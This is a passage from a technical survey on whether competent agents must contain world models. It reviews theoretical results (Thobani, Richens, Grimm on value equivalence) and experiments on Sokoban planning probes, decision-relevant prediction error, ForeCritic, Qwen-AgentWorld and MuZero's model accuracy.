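One of Thobani's counterexamples is a bicycle with a suspension spring. The ground is the exosystem, the spring is the controller, and regulation is perfect when the bicycle is level. Each ground height gives the spring a different length. If the bumps die out according to a fixed rule, so does the spring's motion, and both conditions hold. But the spring's length depends only on the ground beneath it at that moment, so nobody could take the spring off the bicycle and use it to simulate the ground ahead.

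A stricter definition could exclude the spring by requiring that the exosystem has no effect on the controller while regulation is perfect. Thobani's other counterexample meets even this requirement. Waves hit a beach at regular times 0, 1, 2 and so on, alternating between high and low. A rock on the beach contains a clock, because its radioactivity changes in a reliable way. If the wave at time 0 is high, it throws the rock up the beach, out of reach of later waves. If it is low, it pulls the rock down to the seabed, where the rock stays. A theorist can then sort the rock's later states into two groups:

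- Group H: on the beach at an even time, or on the seabed at an odd time.
- Group L: on the beach at an odd time, or on the seabed at an even time.

The rock is in group H exactly when the wave is high and in group L exactly when the wave is low. The rock alternates between the groups without further influence from the sea, so it counts as a model of the waves.

Thobani argues that the rock is not a genuine model because it doesn't use the correspondence to do anything, and because the theorist needed to know the waves to define the groups. To predict the waves from the rock, a person would need a way to tell which group the rock was in without already knowing the waves. In general this could take an infinitely long list, because the clock never returns to an earlier state.

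The point about the list is weaker when the waves are this regular, because anyone who can read the time from the rock can check whether the time is even or odd. But that person would have to supply the rule that the waves alternate, and someone with the right rule could use any clock instead of the rock.

Thobani suggests that a genuine model must make predictions that an agent can use to guide its behaviour, and that this use must help explain the agent's success. The model may also need to work, to some degree, without constant input from what it models. His argument undermines two supposed proofs that agents need models, but it doesn't show that agents can do without them.

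### Extraction by a fixed procedure

The procedure of Richens and colleagues avoids the problem with the rock's groups. It is the same for every agent and environment that their theorem covers, and its only input is the agent's policy. The theorist had to know the waves to find them in the rock, but an observer who questions an agent can work out the transition probabilities from its choices without knowing them beforehand. If the observer puts the same questions to competent agents in two different buildings, the answers give different transition probabilities for each building.

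Neither the table nor the degenerate models can pass this test. The parcel robot's table doesn't take goals as an input, so the observer can't test it by giving it different goals. An agent that planned with the standstill or payout model would fail at many goals, since no action in either model leads from the mail room to the desk.

This reply does not meet Thobani's demand that the model be used. Richens and colleagues claim only that the model is "encoded in the agent's policy" and that learning such a policy is "informationally equivalent" to learning a model. A table that listed a good action for every goal and history would satisfy their theorem, even if the agent never made a prediction. Nobody could store such a table for more than a tiny share of the goals, so a real agent must compute its choices. Researchers must look inside the agent to find out whether it does this by planning.

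### Planning in an agent trained without a model

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets on an eight-by-eight grid. A bad push can make the puzzle unsolvable, so thinking ahead helps. The agent is a three-layer recurrent neural network that runs three rounds of computation, called ticks, before each move. It trained on 250 million moves, and its designers gave it no explicit world model.

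Earlier studies, some by members of the same team, had found that agents of this design beat MuZero at Sokoban and performed better when given extra time to compute. Learned rules of thumb might explain these results, so Bush and colleagues set a stricter test. They count an agent as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences and acts on them.

To find the plans, they trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read the network's activations. For each square of the grid, one probe predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, and another predicted the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Either could also predict "never". The main probes read only 32 numbers per square. After training on 3,000 episodes, these probes did far better on new episodes than probes that read the board directly. The network's activations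 therefore already encoded much of what the agent was going to do.

Together, the predictions for all the squares form routes from boxes to targets. Several routes often grew at once, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. In one level, the initial plan was to push a box down into a corridor, where it would have cut the agent off from another box and target. Over the following ticks, the agent replaced this with a longer route that worked. Bush and colleagues also made the agent stand still for the first five steps of 1,000 episodes, which gave it 15 extra ticks. During those ticks, the plan came to match the agent's later actions more closely.

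To test whether the plans affect behaviour, Bush and colleagues changed them. They used 200 levels in which the agent could reach the boxes by a short or a long path, and 200 in which it could push a box to a target by a short or a long route. The agent normally chose the short option. The researchers added the probe's pattern for "never" to the activations along the short option and the pattern for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. They counted a success when the agent solved the level by the long option, and they compared the results with those for random patterns of similar size:

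| Layer changed | Agent's path, probe patterns | Agent's path, random patterns | Box's route, probe patterns | Box's route, random patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Success rates for the random patterns varied widely, with standard deviations of up to 38 percentage points, but the probe patterns did better on average in every layer. In a separate check on the first 50 million moves of training, the agent gained more from extra thinking time when the probes could read its plans more accurately.

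The interventions are the strongest evidence, because they show that the plans influence the agent's moves. The evidence that the agent evaluates its plans is less conclusive, since it comes from watching plans change, mostly in levels the researchers designed by hand. The probes also recover less than a transition kernel. They show what the agent expects to do and how the boxes will move as a result, but not what would follow from every other action. Still, it is hard to see how the agent could reject the corridor without predicting what a box would do there. That comes close to the kind of use Thobani asks for.

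Finding one agent that plans doesn't prove that every competent agent must plan. Bush and colleagues also found evidence of planning in a Sokoban-playing agent with a different type of network, and preliminary evidence in an agent that plays a small version of Pac-Man. They leave open whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

Sokoban exposes a weakness in the argument from the table. An optimal Sokoban policy is also a table, but it has far too many rows for an agent to learn one by one, and the agent has to play well on levels it never saw in training. It therefore has to work out most of its actions as it plays, and predicting the results of pushes is one way to do that. The parcel robot doesn't have to work out its actions this way because its table has only two rows, which it can learn by trying both routes repeatedly.

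## How the set of adequate models shrinks as tasks are added

An agent with one simple task may need no model, but with enough tasks it must have a nearly complete one. Each added task can rule out models that were good enough before, and value equivalence can be used to count the models that remain.

### Counting the models that remain

Grimm and colleagues (2020) prove that adding a policy or a function can remove models from the value-equivalent class but never add any. The true model always stays in the class if the agent can represent it. Otherwise, the class is empty once it has to cover all policies and all functions.

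Adding a function or a policy doesn't always shrink the set of adequate models. Suppose the agent knows the rewards, so only the transition kernel is in question. Expected next value is linear, so a new function can rule out more models only if it isn't a weighted sum of functions already included. Likewise, a new policy can rule out more models only if, in some state, its action probabilities aren't a weighted sum of those of the policies already included. One policy for each action, such as "always take the corridor" and "always take the lift", therefore covers every possible policy.

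A kernel for $|\mathcal{S}|$ states and $|\mathcal{A}|$ actions has one row of probabilities for each combination of the two, and $|\mathcal{S}||\mathcal{A}|(|\mathcal{S}|-1)$ free numbers in all. For $m$ independent policies and $k$ independent functions, Grimm and colleagues prove that the number still free is at most

$$|\mathcal{S}|\,\big(|\mathcal{S}||\mathcal{A}| - mk\big).$$

Policies and functions multiply, so with $m$ policies in the set, each new function lowers the bound by $m|\mathcal{S}|$.

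A robot in a building with a dock, an east room and a west room has two actions, $a$ and $b$, and either action may lead from any room to any room. The kernel has six rows and 12 free numbers, two per row. The policies "always $a$" and "always $b$" test each row separately. A function that is 1 at the dock and 0 elsewhere fixes the probability of reaching the dock in every row, which leaves one free number per row, the split between east and west. A second function that is 1 in the east room and 0 elsewhere fixes the probability of reaching the east room, and the remaining probability goes to the west room.

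| Independent functions | Free numbers left | Bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 18 |
| 1 | 6 | 12 |
| 2 | 0 | 6 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 |

The bound is loose because the proof treats the kernel as a table of 18 arbitrary numbers and ignores the fact that each row sums to one. It misses one equation per row, six in all. Including them gives an exact count of $|\mathcal{S}|\,(|\mathcal{A}|(|\mathcal{S}|-1) - mk)$, under three conditions:

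- No weighted sum of the functions is constant. A constant function has the same expected next value in every model, so it tests nothing. If the second function were the first plus 1, six numbers would still be free.
- All the true probabilities are positive. If an action always leads to the dock and the function is highest there, only a model that also always leads to the dock can match the expected value, so one function fixes the whole row.
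- The policies are independent in every state. The paper's formal definition requires this in only one state, but the proof relies on the stronger condition. Where two policies choose the same action, they test nothing about the other one.

With only one policy, six of the 12 numbers stay free no matter how many functions the set contains. If the policy is "always $a$", the free numbers are those for $b$. The model has to predict outcomes correctly only for the actions the policies use, and only in the detail the functions depend on.

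### Why one reward may not be enough

Proper value equivalence (PVE) tests a model only on value functions, and each policy has only one value function under a single reward. Grimm and colleagues (2021) show that several models can pass this test even when it covers all policies. The simplest case is a reward that is the same in every state. Every policy then has the same value everywhere, so any kernel gives the right values. The earlier patrol robot, which has only one policy, is another case.

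The parcel robot shows what is missing. Under the policy of always taking the corridor, the mail room is worth 15 and the desk 20. If a model pays $\tilde{r}$ for taking the corridor and puts its chance of success at $p$, it gets the mail room's value right whenever

$$\tilde{r} + 0.8\,[\,20p + 15(1-p)\,] = 15, \qquad \text{or} \qquad \tilde{r} + 4p = 3.$$

The true values, $\tilde{r} = 0$ and $p = 0.75$, satisfy this equation, but so does a model in which the corridor gives a reward of 3 and leads nowhere. Both models are PVE for all deterministic policies.

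Now suppose the robot can also keep the parcel when it reaches the desk, in which case it stays there and earns nothing. A robot that always takes the corridor and always keeps the parcel never earns anything, so both rooms are worth 0. The model must now have $\tilde{r} = 0$, and the equation above then gives $p = 0.75$, so adding a choice in one room has fixed the model's prediction for an action in the other.

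In general, each row of a model has $|\mathcal{S}|$ unknowns, namely a reward and $|\mathcal{S}|-1$ free probabilities. Any policy that takes the action in question gives one equation. Switching that policy's action in each of the other states, one at a time, gives one more equation per state, as long as the switch changes that state's value. If every switch changes the value under every deterministic policy, a single reward function is therefore enough to determine the whole model. PVE allows false models only where some choices are missing or make no difference to value. In the example, the model can still be wrong about where the robot goes while it keeps the parcel, because a robot that never hands anything over earns nothing wherever it is.

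### Why many rewards are

Suppose each errand comes with its own reward for being in each state, and the model has to use that reward with a single kernel of its own. Write the rewards as a list $r$ and a policy's transition probabilities as a matrix $P$. The Bellman equation is then $v = r + \gamma P v$, which has the solution

$$v = (I - \gamma P)^{-1}\, r.$$

Let the model's matrix be $\tilde{P}$. If it gives the right values for $|\mathcal{S}|$ linearly independent rewards, then $(I - \gamma\tilde{P})^{-1}$ and $(I - \gamma P)^{-1}$ have the same effect on every reward. The two inverses are therefore equal, so $\tilde{P} = P$. Repeating the argument for the policy "always take $a$", for each action $a$, fixes every row of the kernel. Only $|\mathcal{S}|-1$ rewards are needed if no nontrivial weighted sum of them is constant.

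The argument assumes that the model uses the true rewards. If the reward could be chosen separately for each task, any transition matrix $\tilde{P}$ would be adequate, because the reward $(I - \gamma\tilde{P})v$ gives the policy its correct value $v$.

In the earlier example of a robot with a charging dock, adding a task rules out a false model. Action $a$ leads from the dock to the east room with probability 0.4, but a model that set this probability to 0 was adequate when only the dock gave a reward. Suppose a second task gives a reward of 1 for each step the robot starts in the east room. With a discount factor of 0.9, the true value of always choosing $a$, starting from the dock, is about 2.48, but the model gives a value of 0 because its robot never goes east.

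The robot in that example can choose only one number per action, the probability of going east, with the rest split equally. It can value "always $a$" correctly for the old errand by setting this number to 0, or for the new errand by setting it to about 0.46, but not for both, so the class of adequate models is now empty. When tasks are added, an agent with limited capacity may have to give up a small, exact model for a compromise.

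A large set of errands may not be independent. Suppose two pictures are straight, and each has a 0.1 chance per step of going crooked and staying that way. They might slip separately, or a slamming door might always knock both crooked at once. An errand that gives a reward while the first picture is straight has the same value in either case. So does any errand that adds up separate rewards for the two pictures, provided the robot's policy does not depend on the pictures. An errand that gives a reward of 1 per step only while both are straight does distinguish the two cases. With a discount factor of 0.8, it is worth 3.57 if the pictures slip together and 2.84 if they slip separately.

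### What no number of errands can fix

Some parts of the environment stay free however long the list of errands grows. Divide the state into two parts, $x$ and $y$, and suppose that

- every reward depends only on $x$;
- every policy looks only at $x$;
- the next $x$ depends only on the current $x$ and the action.

For every errand, the value of every policy then depends only on $x$, so no combination of these value functions can test how the model predicts $y$ given $x$.

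In the building with ten pictures, $x$ is the robot's location and $y$ is the arrangement of the pictures. The kernel has 3,072 rows with 2,047 free numbers each, or about 6.3 million in total. Delivery errands can fix only one number per row, the probability that the robot is at the desk one step later. However many errands are added, they can fix only 3,072 numbers.

The independence only has to hold in one direction. Even if the robot can knock pictures down, its model doesn't have to predict this as long as a fallen picture never affects where the robot can go. If fallen pictures can block the corridor, the third condition fails, and the model has to include them. A reward for straight pictures breaks the first condition, and a policy that depends on a picture breaks the second, as in the earlier example of the light on the wall.

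### Tasks that involve only some actions

The results of Richens and colleagues can also be narrowed to a limited set of tasks. In the preprint *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (2026), Khetarpal, Comanici, Richens and colleagues consider an agent with skills such as "pick up the red block". Each skill has an intent, the result it is supposed to produce. A skill is afforded in a state if using it there comes close enough to producing that result. Picking up a block is afforded when the gripper can reach it and nothing is on top of it.

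They prove that if an agent is competent at long sequences of tasks using afforded skills, its policy must encode a model of those skills in the states that afford them. The proof uses the same kind of bet as before. The policy of a robot arm that does well must therefore encode how often its grip fails on an uncovered block, but the theorem doesn't require it to encode what would happen if the arm grabbed a block from the bottom of a pile.

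The assumption about competence is also weaker. The agent's chance of success may fall short of the best possible by up to $\zeta$, and on any given task it may miss even this standard with probability up to $\delta$. When each bet covers $n$ attempts, which takes a goal depth of $2n+1$, the typical error in the recovered probabilities is at most about

$$\frac{1}{2}\sqrt{\frac{1+\zeta}{n(1-\zeta)}}.$$

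With 500 attempts, $\zeta = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, this is 0.025, and the chance that an error exceeds 0.045 is less than one in a thousand.

The proof makes the strong assumption that the agent's failures on different tasks are independent. An agent that misunderstands one skill will probably fail most of the tasks that test it, and then asking more questions doesn't average out the mistake.

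The model in this theorem is partial only in the actions it covers. For each afforded skill, it gives the probability of every complete next state, including any irrelevant objects in view, because the tasks can refer to any state. Of the policies and functions counted earlier, Khetarpal and colleagues restrict the policies, while a delivery robot's rewards restrict the functions. A realistic list of tasks would probably restrict both.

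Khetarpal and colleagues also argue that partial models make planning faster. If only one sequence of five actions solves a task, random search among ten actions takes 100,000 tries on average, while search among three afforded actions takes 243. But the search never succeeds if the three don't include a necessary action, so the researchers propose giving the other actions a small probability. In a simulation, a robot arm had to gather blocks, and a language model predicted the results of the arm's actions. Limiting the search to actions that the language model judged to be afforded raised the average reward from 0.79 to 1.56 with five blocks and from −0.84 to 0.21 with seven. Each average comes from only four runs. The results show that a partial model is useful, but not that it is necessary.

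### How many independent questions the training asks

The theorems describe what an adequate model must contain, but they don't guarantee that training will produce one. In the experiments mentioned earlier, Vakalis found that a model stored as many of four hidden variables as there were independent combinations in its prediction targets, a number Vakalis calls the supervision rank. The targets $x + y$ and $2x + 2y$ count as one combination, just as a weighted sum of functions already included adds nothing to Grimm and colleagues' count.

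The pattern also held when the model learned the combinations through the part of the network that predicts value. As the rank rose from one to four, a linear readout could recover 0.11, 0.27, 0.47 and 0.55 of the variation in the four variables. Giving more weight to a single prediction did not make the model store a second combination, and shuffling the targets between training examples removed the effect. Vakalis therefore treats learning the value of a single reward, in this setting, as the rank-one case of value equivalence. A family of different values can have a higher rank, even though training sums their errors into one number.

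This is an empirical pattern in small artificial environments, with targets that are linear in the hidden variables. It disappeared when all four variables were visible in every image, because learning to reconstruct the images was then enough to make the model store all four. A model can therefore contain much more than its tasks require.

A model trained only on prediction may also not learn a variable that barely improves its predictions. In another environment, a hidden coefficient controlled how strongly one signal carried over from each step to the next. It could be estimated from the input sequence, but Vakalis could not recover it from models trained only to predict the next input. Knowing it would have reduced their prediction loss by only about 0.3%. Training a model to predict the coefficient directly made it recoverable, although one of the two runs needed ten times the weight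 on that prediction. Vakalis describes this analysis as exploratory, but it suggests that a direct question about a variable can make a model learn it when general prediction provides little incentive.

### From right values to right choices

The counts above are for models that must get values right, but a competent agent only has to choose well, which can require knowing much less. Suppose the parcel robot could face any possible reward for being in each of its two rooms. It should take the corridor if the desk has the higher reward, and the lift if the mail room does, because the lift more often leaves it in the mail room. To follow this rule, the robot only needs to know that the corridor works more often than the lift. But to give the right value for "always take the corridor" under even one of these rewards, where the two rooms' rewards differ, a model must put the corridor's chance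 of success at exactly 0.75.

Some tasks close this gap because an error in value leads to a wrong choice. Suppose someone offers the robot a fixed payment to give up its original delivery job, which is worth 15 from the mail room. The robot should accept any offer above 15 and refuse any below. If it gets every such choice right, it must behave as if it valued the job at exactly 15. Given the rewards, only a success probability of 0.75 produces that value. Richens and colleagues' bets work the same way.

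When tasks like these are included, the minimal and broad answers are largely the same result for different ranges of tasks. Each task adds constraints that an adequate model has to satisfy. The set of adequate models is therefore huge for a delivery robot with one errand, but it shrinks to a single model, up to a small error, for an agent that does well on every deep goal about every state.

The theorems still apply to different agents. Richens and colleagues' result can apply to an agent that never plans with a model, but Grimm and colleagues' result does not.

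Neither result establishes how broad an agent's tasks are in practice. Their breadth depends on how many independent features of the environment they involve, not on how many tasks there are. A thousand deliveries to the same desk put no more constraint on how the robot's model represents the pictures than one delivery does, but a single request to keep the seascape straight requires the model to predict when that picture will slip.

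## Experiments comparing task-focused models with full predictive models

A small model may be adequate for an agent's tasks without being the best model for the agent to learn. Training only for those tasks leaves more capacity for what matters to them, but it also discards most of what the agent could learn from its observations. Experiments give some support to both task-focused and full predictive models.

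### Models too small for their environment

In 2020, Grimm and colleagues compared value-equivalent models with maximum-likelihood models on three small problems. These were a four-room maze, Catch (in which a paddle has to meet a falling ball) and cart-pole (in which a moving cart has to keep a pole upright). They collected data by acting at random, fitted both kinds of model to it, learned a policy from each model and tested each policy in the real environment.

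They also restricted the models' capacity. In the maze and Catch, each model was a transition matrix of limited rank $k$, so all its rows had to be combinations of the same $k$ rows. The value-equivalent models usually produced better policies, and their lead was largest under the tightest restrictions.

The value-equivalent and full predictive models had the same data and capacity, so the difference in performance came from the training loss. In some tests, the value-equivalent loss used the true value functions of randomly generated policies, which an agent still learning about its environment wouldn't have. Other tests used only functions that the agent could represent, such as random neural networks, and the value-equivalent models still did better in most of them. The experiments don't show that leaving details of the environment out of a model helps an agent with capacity to spare,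 and none of them included a change of reward after training.

### Where a model's errors fall

Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?*, point out that a model's accuracy one step ahead is often a poor guide to how well an agent will perform with it, a problem called objective mismatch. Researchers still often judge models by their overall accuracy. The paper's survey of recent work on video-generating world models found that some researchers measure how realistic the videos look and then claim that the model is useful for making decisions.

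Wang, Fan and Huang (2026), in *Not All Errors Matter*, tested whether it matters where the errors fall. In their eight-by-eight grid world, an agent has 60 steps to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. Twelve numbers describe the state, and six of them matter to the task: the positions of the agent and the key, whether the agent is carrying the key and whether the door is open. The other six are distractions, such as a colour and a wandering object.

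Their measure, decision-relevant prediction error (DRPE), compares a predicted sequence of states $\hat{s}_t$ with the true sequence $s_t$ over $H = 10$ steps:

$$\text{DRPE} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{H}\sum_{t=1}^{H}\sum_j w_j\,(\hat{s}_{t,j} - s_{t,j})^2\right].$$

The weights $w_j$ add up to one and are zero for the distractions. Total error uses the same formula with equal weights on all twelve variables.

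Wang and colleagues built 48 models by adding noise to the true dynamics, which let them choose where the errors fell. Every model worked with the same planner. Four of the results were:

| Noise on relevant variables | Noise on distractions | Total error | DRPE | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | none | 0.020 | 0 | 97% |
| none | 0.3 | 0.151 | 0 | 97% |
| none | 1.2 | 1.864 | 0 | 97% |
| 0.35 | 0.1 | 0.152 | 0.235 | 37% |

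The second and fourth models have almost the same total error, but their success rates differ by 60 percentage points. Across all 48 models, the rank correlation with success was −0.32 for total error and −0.98 for DRPE, where −1 would mean that a higher error always went with less success.

The second figure is less impressive than it looks. The planner uses only the six relevant variables, so noise on the others cannot affect its choices. In these models, success and DRPE both depend only on the noise in the relevant variables, so a correlation near −1 mainly confirms that more of this noise lowers success. Wang and colleagues themselves say that decisions depend by definition on decision-relevant variables. The experiment does establish that total error can be almost useless for ranking models.

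They then added a second task, in which the colour determines which of two squares is the goal and which is a hazard. They compared two models, one with noise on the colour and one with the same amount of noise on another distraction. Both had succeeded 97% of the time in the first task. In the second, the model with noise on the colour succeeded only 82% of the time and the other still succeeded 97% of the time, although the first model's total error was slightly lower. A model that had left out the colour because the first task didn't need it couldn't have told the goal from the hazard.

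### When a network learns only the relevant variables

Learned models gave very different results. Wang and colleagues trained a neural network on 20,000 recorded transitions, using five versions of the loss:

| What the loss emphasized | Success | Total error | DRPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| all variables equally | 75% | 0.145 | 0.076 |
| picking up the key and opening the door | 79% | 0.128 | 0.043 |
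| irrelevant variables | 40% | 0.168 | 0.105 |
| relevant variables | 35% | 0.111 | 0.020 |
| relevant variables only | 4% | 0.102 | 0.011 |

The network that learned only the relevant variables had the lowest error by both measures but the worst success rate. Wang and colleagues explain that as it made predictions from its own earlier predictions, it drifted away from the kinds of states it had seen in training. The second version did slightly better than the first, but the difference is too small to be meaningful given the variation between training runs.

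This result is evidence against a way of training, not against the theory of small models. In this grid world, the distractions don't affect the six relevant variables, so a model of those six alone could predict them perfectly. The network failed to learn such a model that worked in planning. The five versions differed only in their loss, so the experiment didn't test a smaller network that never received the distractions as input, which might have done better.

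Another failure shows that average error can be misleading even when it is measured on the right variables. A network was trained on 12,000 random transitions, in which the agent rarely picked up the key. When the agent did pick it up, the network predicted a value of 0.19 for "carrying the key", where anything below 0.5 counted as "no". A planner using this network therefore predicted that the door would stay shut, and it never reached the goal. Yet the network's average error on that variable was 0.070, lower than the 0.080 of a network trained on more balanced data.

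An agent also has to find out which variables are relevant. Wang and colleagues tried to estimate this from exploratory data, but their estimates put around 40% of the weight on the distractions. With those weights, DRPE predicted success no better than total error did. Including just one irrelevant variable weakened the correlation among the 48 models from −0.98 to −0.45.

### Choosing a program without predicting its run

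In *Predict the Reward, Not the World*, Lee, Yang and colleagues (2026) went further and left out the prediction of events. They worked with agents that write machine-learning programs, run them and keep the best. A run can take hours, so some agents use a language model to work out how two programs would perform, then run only the predicted winner. Lee and colleagues trained a network called ForeCritic to predict the likely winner directly.

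Their main theoretical argument is that a predicted run contains no new evidence. The language model computes it from the task and the code, so the best possible selector that predicts a run first cannot beat the best one that decides directly from the same inputs. A real network has limited time and skill, though, so writing out the steps of a run might still help it reach a better answer.

They also show how predicting everything can mislead a limited model. Suppose program A succeeds with probability 0.8 and program B with probability 0.3. The log of each run also contains ten yes-or-no entries that have nothing to do with success. Each is "yes" with probability 0.1 for A and 0.9 for B. A model that has only one number per program, and must use it for all eleven entries, fits the logs best with

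$$\frac{0.8 + 10 \times 0.1}{11} \approx 0.16 \quad\text{for A}, \qquad \frac{0.3 + 10 \times 0.9}{11} \approx 0.85 \quad\text{for B},$$

so it chooses B. If the same model learns only from the success entry, it gets 0.8 and 0.3 and chooses A.

ForeCritic learned from 5,000 pairs of programs whose scores were known from real runs. On 12,438 other pairs, it picked the better program 79.4% of the time, compared with 54.5% for the same network before this training. General-purpose language models were right between 53% and 62% of the time, even when they reasoned about the programs first. The test pairs came from the same 26 tasks as the training pairs, and many of the programs appeared in both sets. On the 501 pairs in which both programs were new, ForeCritic was right 71.5% of the time.

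Lee and colleagues also put ForeCritic into three existing agents and tried each on ten tasks. The average time per task fell by a factor of 4.4 to 7.5. The average scores of two agents stayed within 0.01 of the originals, and the third agent's rose from 0.527 to 0.607. They scored only one run per task, and the averages mix different scales, including some where lower is better.

ForeCritic and its untrained version had the same architecture and inputs, so comparing them shows that learning from real runs helps a great deal. None of the rival systems learned to predict runs from the same 5,000 pairs, so the experiments leave open whether predicting the winner is better than predicting the run. In two of the three agents, ForeCritic replaced real runs rather than predicted ones, which accounts for much of the time saved.

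ForeCritic also works only for the one question it was trained on. A user who wanted the program that needs the least memory would have to retrain it, but could find that program from an accurate prediction of the whole run.

### Full prediction with a narrow policy

An agent can also learn a full model but give its policy only part of it. Feng and colleagues built their system, MIST-WM, on DreamerV3 and kept its loss term for reconstructing observations. They added a mask that scales each variable in the model's internal code by a number between 0 and 1. Training favours masks that suppress most variables while the rest still predict the reward. The policy and value function receive only the masked code.

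In simulated robot tasks, MIST-WM learned faster than DreamerV3 and got better results on most of them. All the agents in a given benchmark used the same method to learn a policy, but MIST-WM also chose its own exploratory actions, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of its mask, which hides irrelevant variables from the policy. Feng and colleagues tested the mask separately by removing it and keeping the rest. Performance fell, and on new tasks this did more harm than removing any other part of the training objective. The mask therefore seems to help the policy generalize.

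Which information to mask is not always obvious, because information that a task doesn't require can still help a policy find another way to do it. Positions alone were sufficient for one policy to learn to stack blocks by picking one up, lifting it and putting it down. A policy that also received the blocks' orientations found a shortcut, rolling one block onto another when they were close together.

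None of Feng and colleagues' tests removed the reconstruction of observations, so they give no evidence that the model itself should be narrow. The clearest evidence on whether it should be still comes from EfficientZero, which lost more than half of its score without its consistency loss. That loss provides far denser training targets than the reward does.

A network can benefit from such targets without reconstructing images. TD-MPC2, which has no decoder, beat both MIST-WM and the Dreamer-based agents on one task, in which a simulated arm had to reach a small target. Feng and colleagues suggest that the different training objectives explain its lead there.

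A full model can also let an agent switch tasks without gathering more experience, but none of these experiments compared this benefit with the capacity a full model uses.

### Why deployed systems know more than their tasks require

Developers of language models mostly start with broad prediction, training a network to predict all kinds of text, including recipes, court judgments and computer code. The loss counts every word, whether or not it will matter to a user. The network keeps what it learned about recipes even if a company then uses it only to answer questions about train times.

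Some developers now also train language models to predict environments. The Qwen Team, which develops Alibaba's language models, describes two such models in *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026). They simulate seven kinds of environment, including web search, command-line terminals and Android phones. The team trained them on more than ten million recorded interactions. Each model predicts what an agent will observe after its next action, given the history of the interaction. Phone and computer screens are represented as text.

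These predictions include many details an agent doesn't need. When an agent copies a software project from the internet, the terminal prints how many objects it has received, their total size and the download speed. An agent that wants to edit the project only needs to know whether the copy worked, but the simulator is trained to predict the exact text on the screen.

The Qwen Team reports that agents improved more when they practised in both simulated and real environments than in real ones alone, and that training an agent to predict observations before teaching it to act improved its results on seven benchmarks. The second improvement doesn't necessarily come from knowing the environments better, because predicting observations also exercises reasoning, instruction following and the handling of long texts, which are useful to an agent in other ways, according to *Qwen-AgentWorld*.

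The paper also cites Richens and colleagues' theorem as proof that general agents need world models. But the theorem concerns what an agent must have learned to succeed at a given range of goals. The Qwen models can predict terminal output because they were trained on it directly, and they could do so even if no agent's task depended on it.

The knowledge a task requires is therefore only a lower bound on what a competent system contains. Finding detailed knowledge of an environment in a language model doesn't show that its tasks forced it to learn that knowledge. For the same reason, we can't conclude that a system lacks some piece of knowledge just because its task can provably be done without it.

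## How accurate MuZero-style models are away from the training policy

An agent gets its training data by acting, so most of the data concern actions it already prefers. MuZero's loss compares predictions only with what followed the actions the agent took. If the parcel robot has always taken the corridor, no term in the loss depends on what its model predicts for the lift. The network still predicts a reward and a value for a lift ride, but these predictions are extrapolated from other actions and have never been checked against data.

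A planner searching for a better policy has to consider actions like this one. Picking the action with the highest predicted value also favours actions that the model overestimates. Suppose the corridor is worth 15 and the model predicts this correctly. The lift is worth 13, but the model is equally likely to predict 10 or 16. The lift's prediction is right on average, but the planner takes the lift whenever the prediction is 16, so it picks the worse route half the time. Researchers call it model exploitation when a planner chooses a plan that looks good only because the model is wrong.

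### Testing MuZero's model on other policies

In *What model does MuZero learn?* (2023), He, Moerland and colleagues measured these errors. They trained MuZero agents on the pole-balancing task Cart Pole, a deterministic version of Lunar Lander (in which a spacecraft must land safely) and the Atari game Breakout. They saved each agent's networks at several points in training.

To measure the error, they start from a real state and take a sequence of $h$ actions. They compare the discounted rewards $r$ that the environment gives with the rewards $u$ that the model predicts for the same actions:

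$$\Big|\sum_{k=0}^{h-1}\gamma^k r_{t+k} - \sum_{k=0}^{h-1}\gamma^k u^k\Big|.$$

In the earlier example of MuZero's search, going to the desk and handing over the parcel is worth $0.8 \times 9 = 7.2$. A model that predicts a reward of 8 instead of 9 gives 6.4, an error of 0.8. To get the error for a whole policy, He and colleagues average the signed differences over all the sequences the policy might produce, then take the absolute value, so errors in opposite directions can cancel. The measure leaves out the network's own value estimates, so it tests only the learned dynamics and rewards.

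| | Cart Pole | Lunar Lander | Breakout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents | 30 | 30 | 20 |
| Training steps | 100,000 | 1,000,000 | 500,000 |
| Longest horizon, agent's own policy | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| Length of sequences, all actions | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| Search without the policy prior | partly works | fails | fails |
| Search with the policy prior | beats the prior | beats the prior | does not beat the prior |

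The figure of 20 for Breakout comes from the paper's text, but its list of settings shows only ten random seeds.

Even on the agent's own policy, the error was close to zero only for the first few steps, and it rose steadily over the rest of the steps that MuZero predicts ahead in training. The models were therefore not fully value equivalent even for the policy that generated their data.

He and colleagues then tried every possible action sequence of a given length (256 from each state in Cart Pole). The less likely the agent was to choose a sequence, the larger the model's error tended to be. This pattern held in all three environments and seemed to become clearer with training, possibly because the agents' choices became less random.

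Most of the unlikely action sequences are bad ones that no sensible agent would choose, so these errors might not matter. In the more important test, each saved model was used to evaluate the same agent's policies from different points in training. Every model was most accurate on the policy from its own stage. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, early models made large errors when evaluating the better policies the agent learned later. An agent can't find a better policy by planning if its model gives that policy the wrong value. The effect was weaker in Breakout, where the policies may not earn different rewards within five steps. With a horizon of 50 steps, the errors were much larger and the pattern was stronger.

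Finally, He and colleagues tested how well the agents could plan with their models. They replaced the value network's estimates at the end of each simulated path with the rewards from random play inside the model, so that the results would depend on the model itself. They also compared searches guided by the policy prior (the action probabilities from MuZero's network) with searches that gave every action the same prior probability.

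Without the prior, search with the learned model had some success in Cart Pole, but far less than search with the true dynamics, and it failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. With the prior, search improved on the network's policy in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, but by much less than with the true dynamics. In Breakout, removing the prior did not hurt search with the learned model more than it hurt search with the true dynamics, so model error may not be the only reason that search failed there.

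He et al. speculate that MuZero's model helps mainly by giving the network a better way to represent values and policies, and much less by letting the agent discover new plans.

### How the policy prior guards against model error

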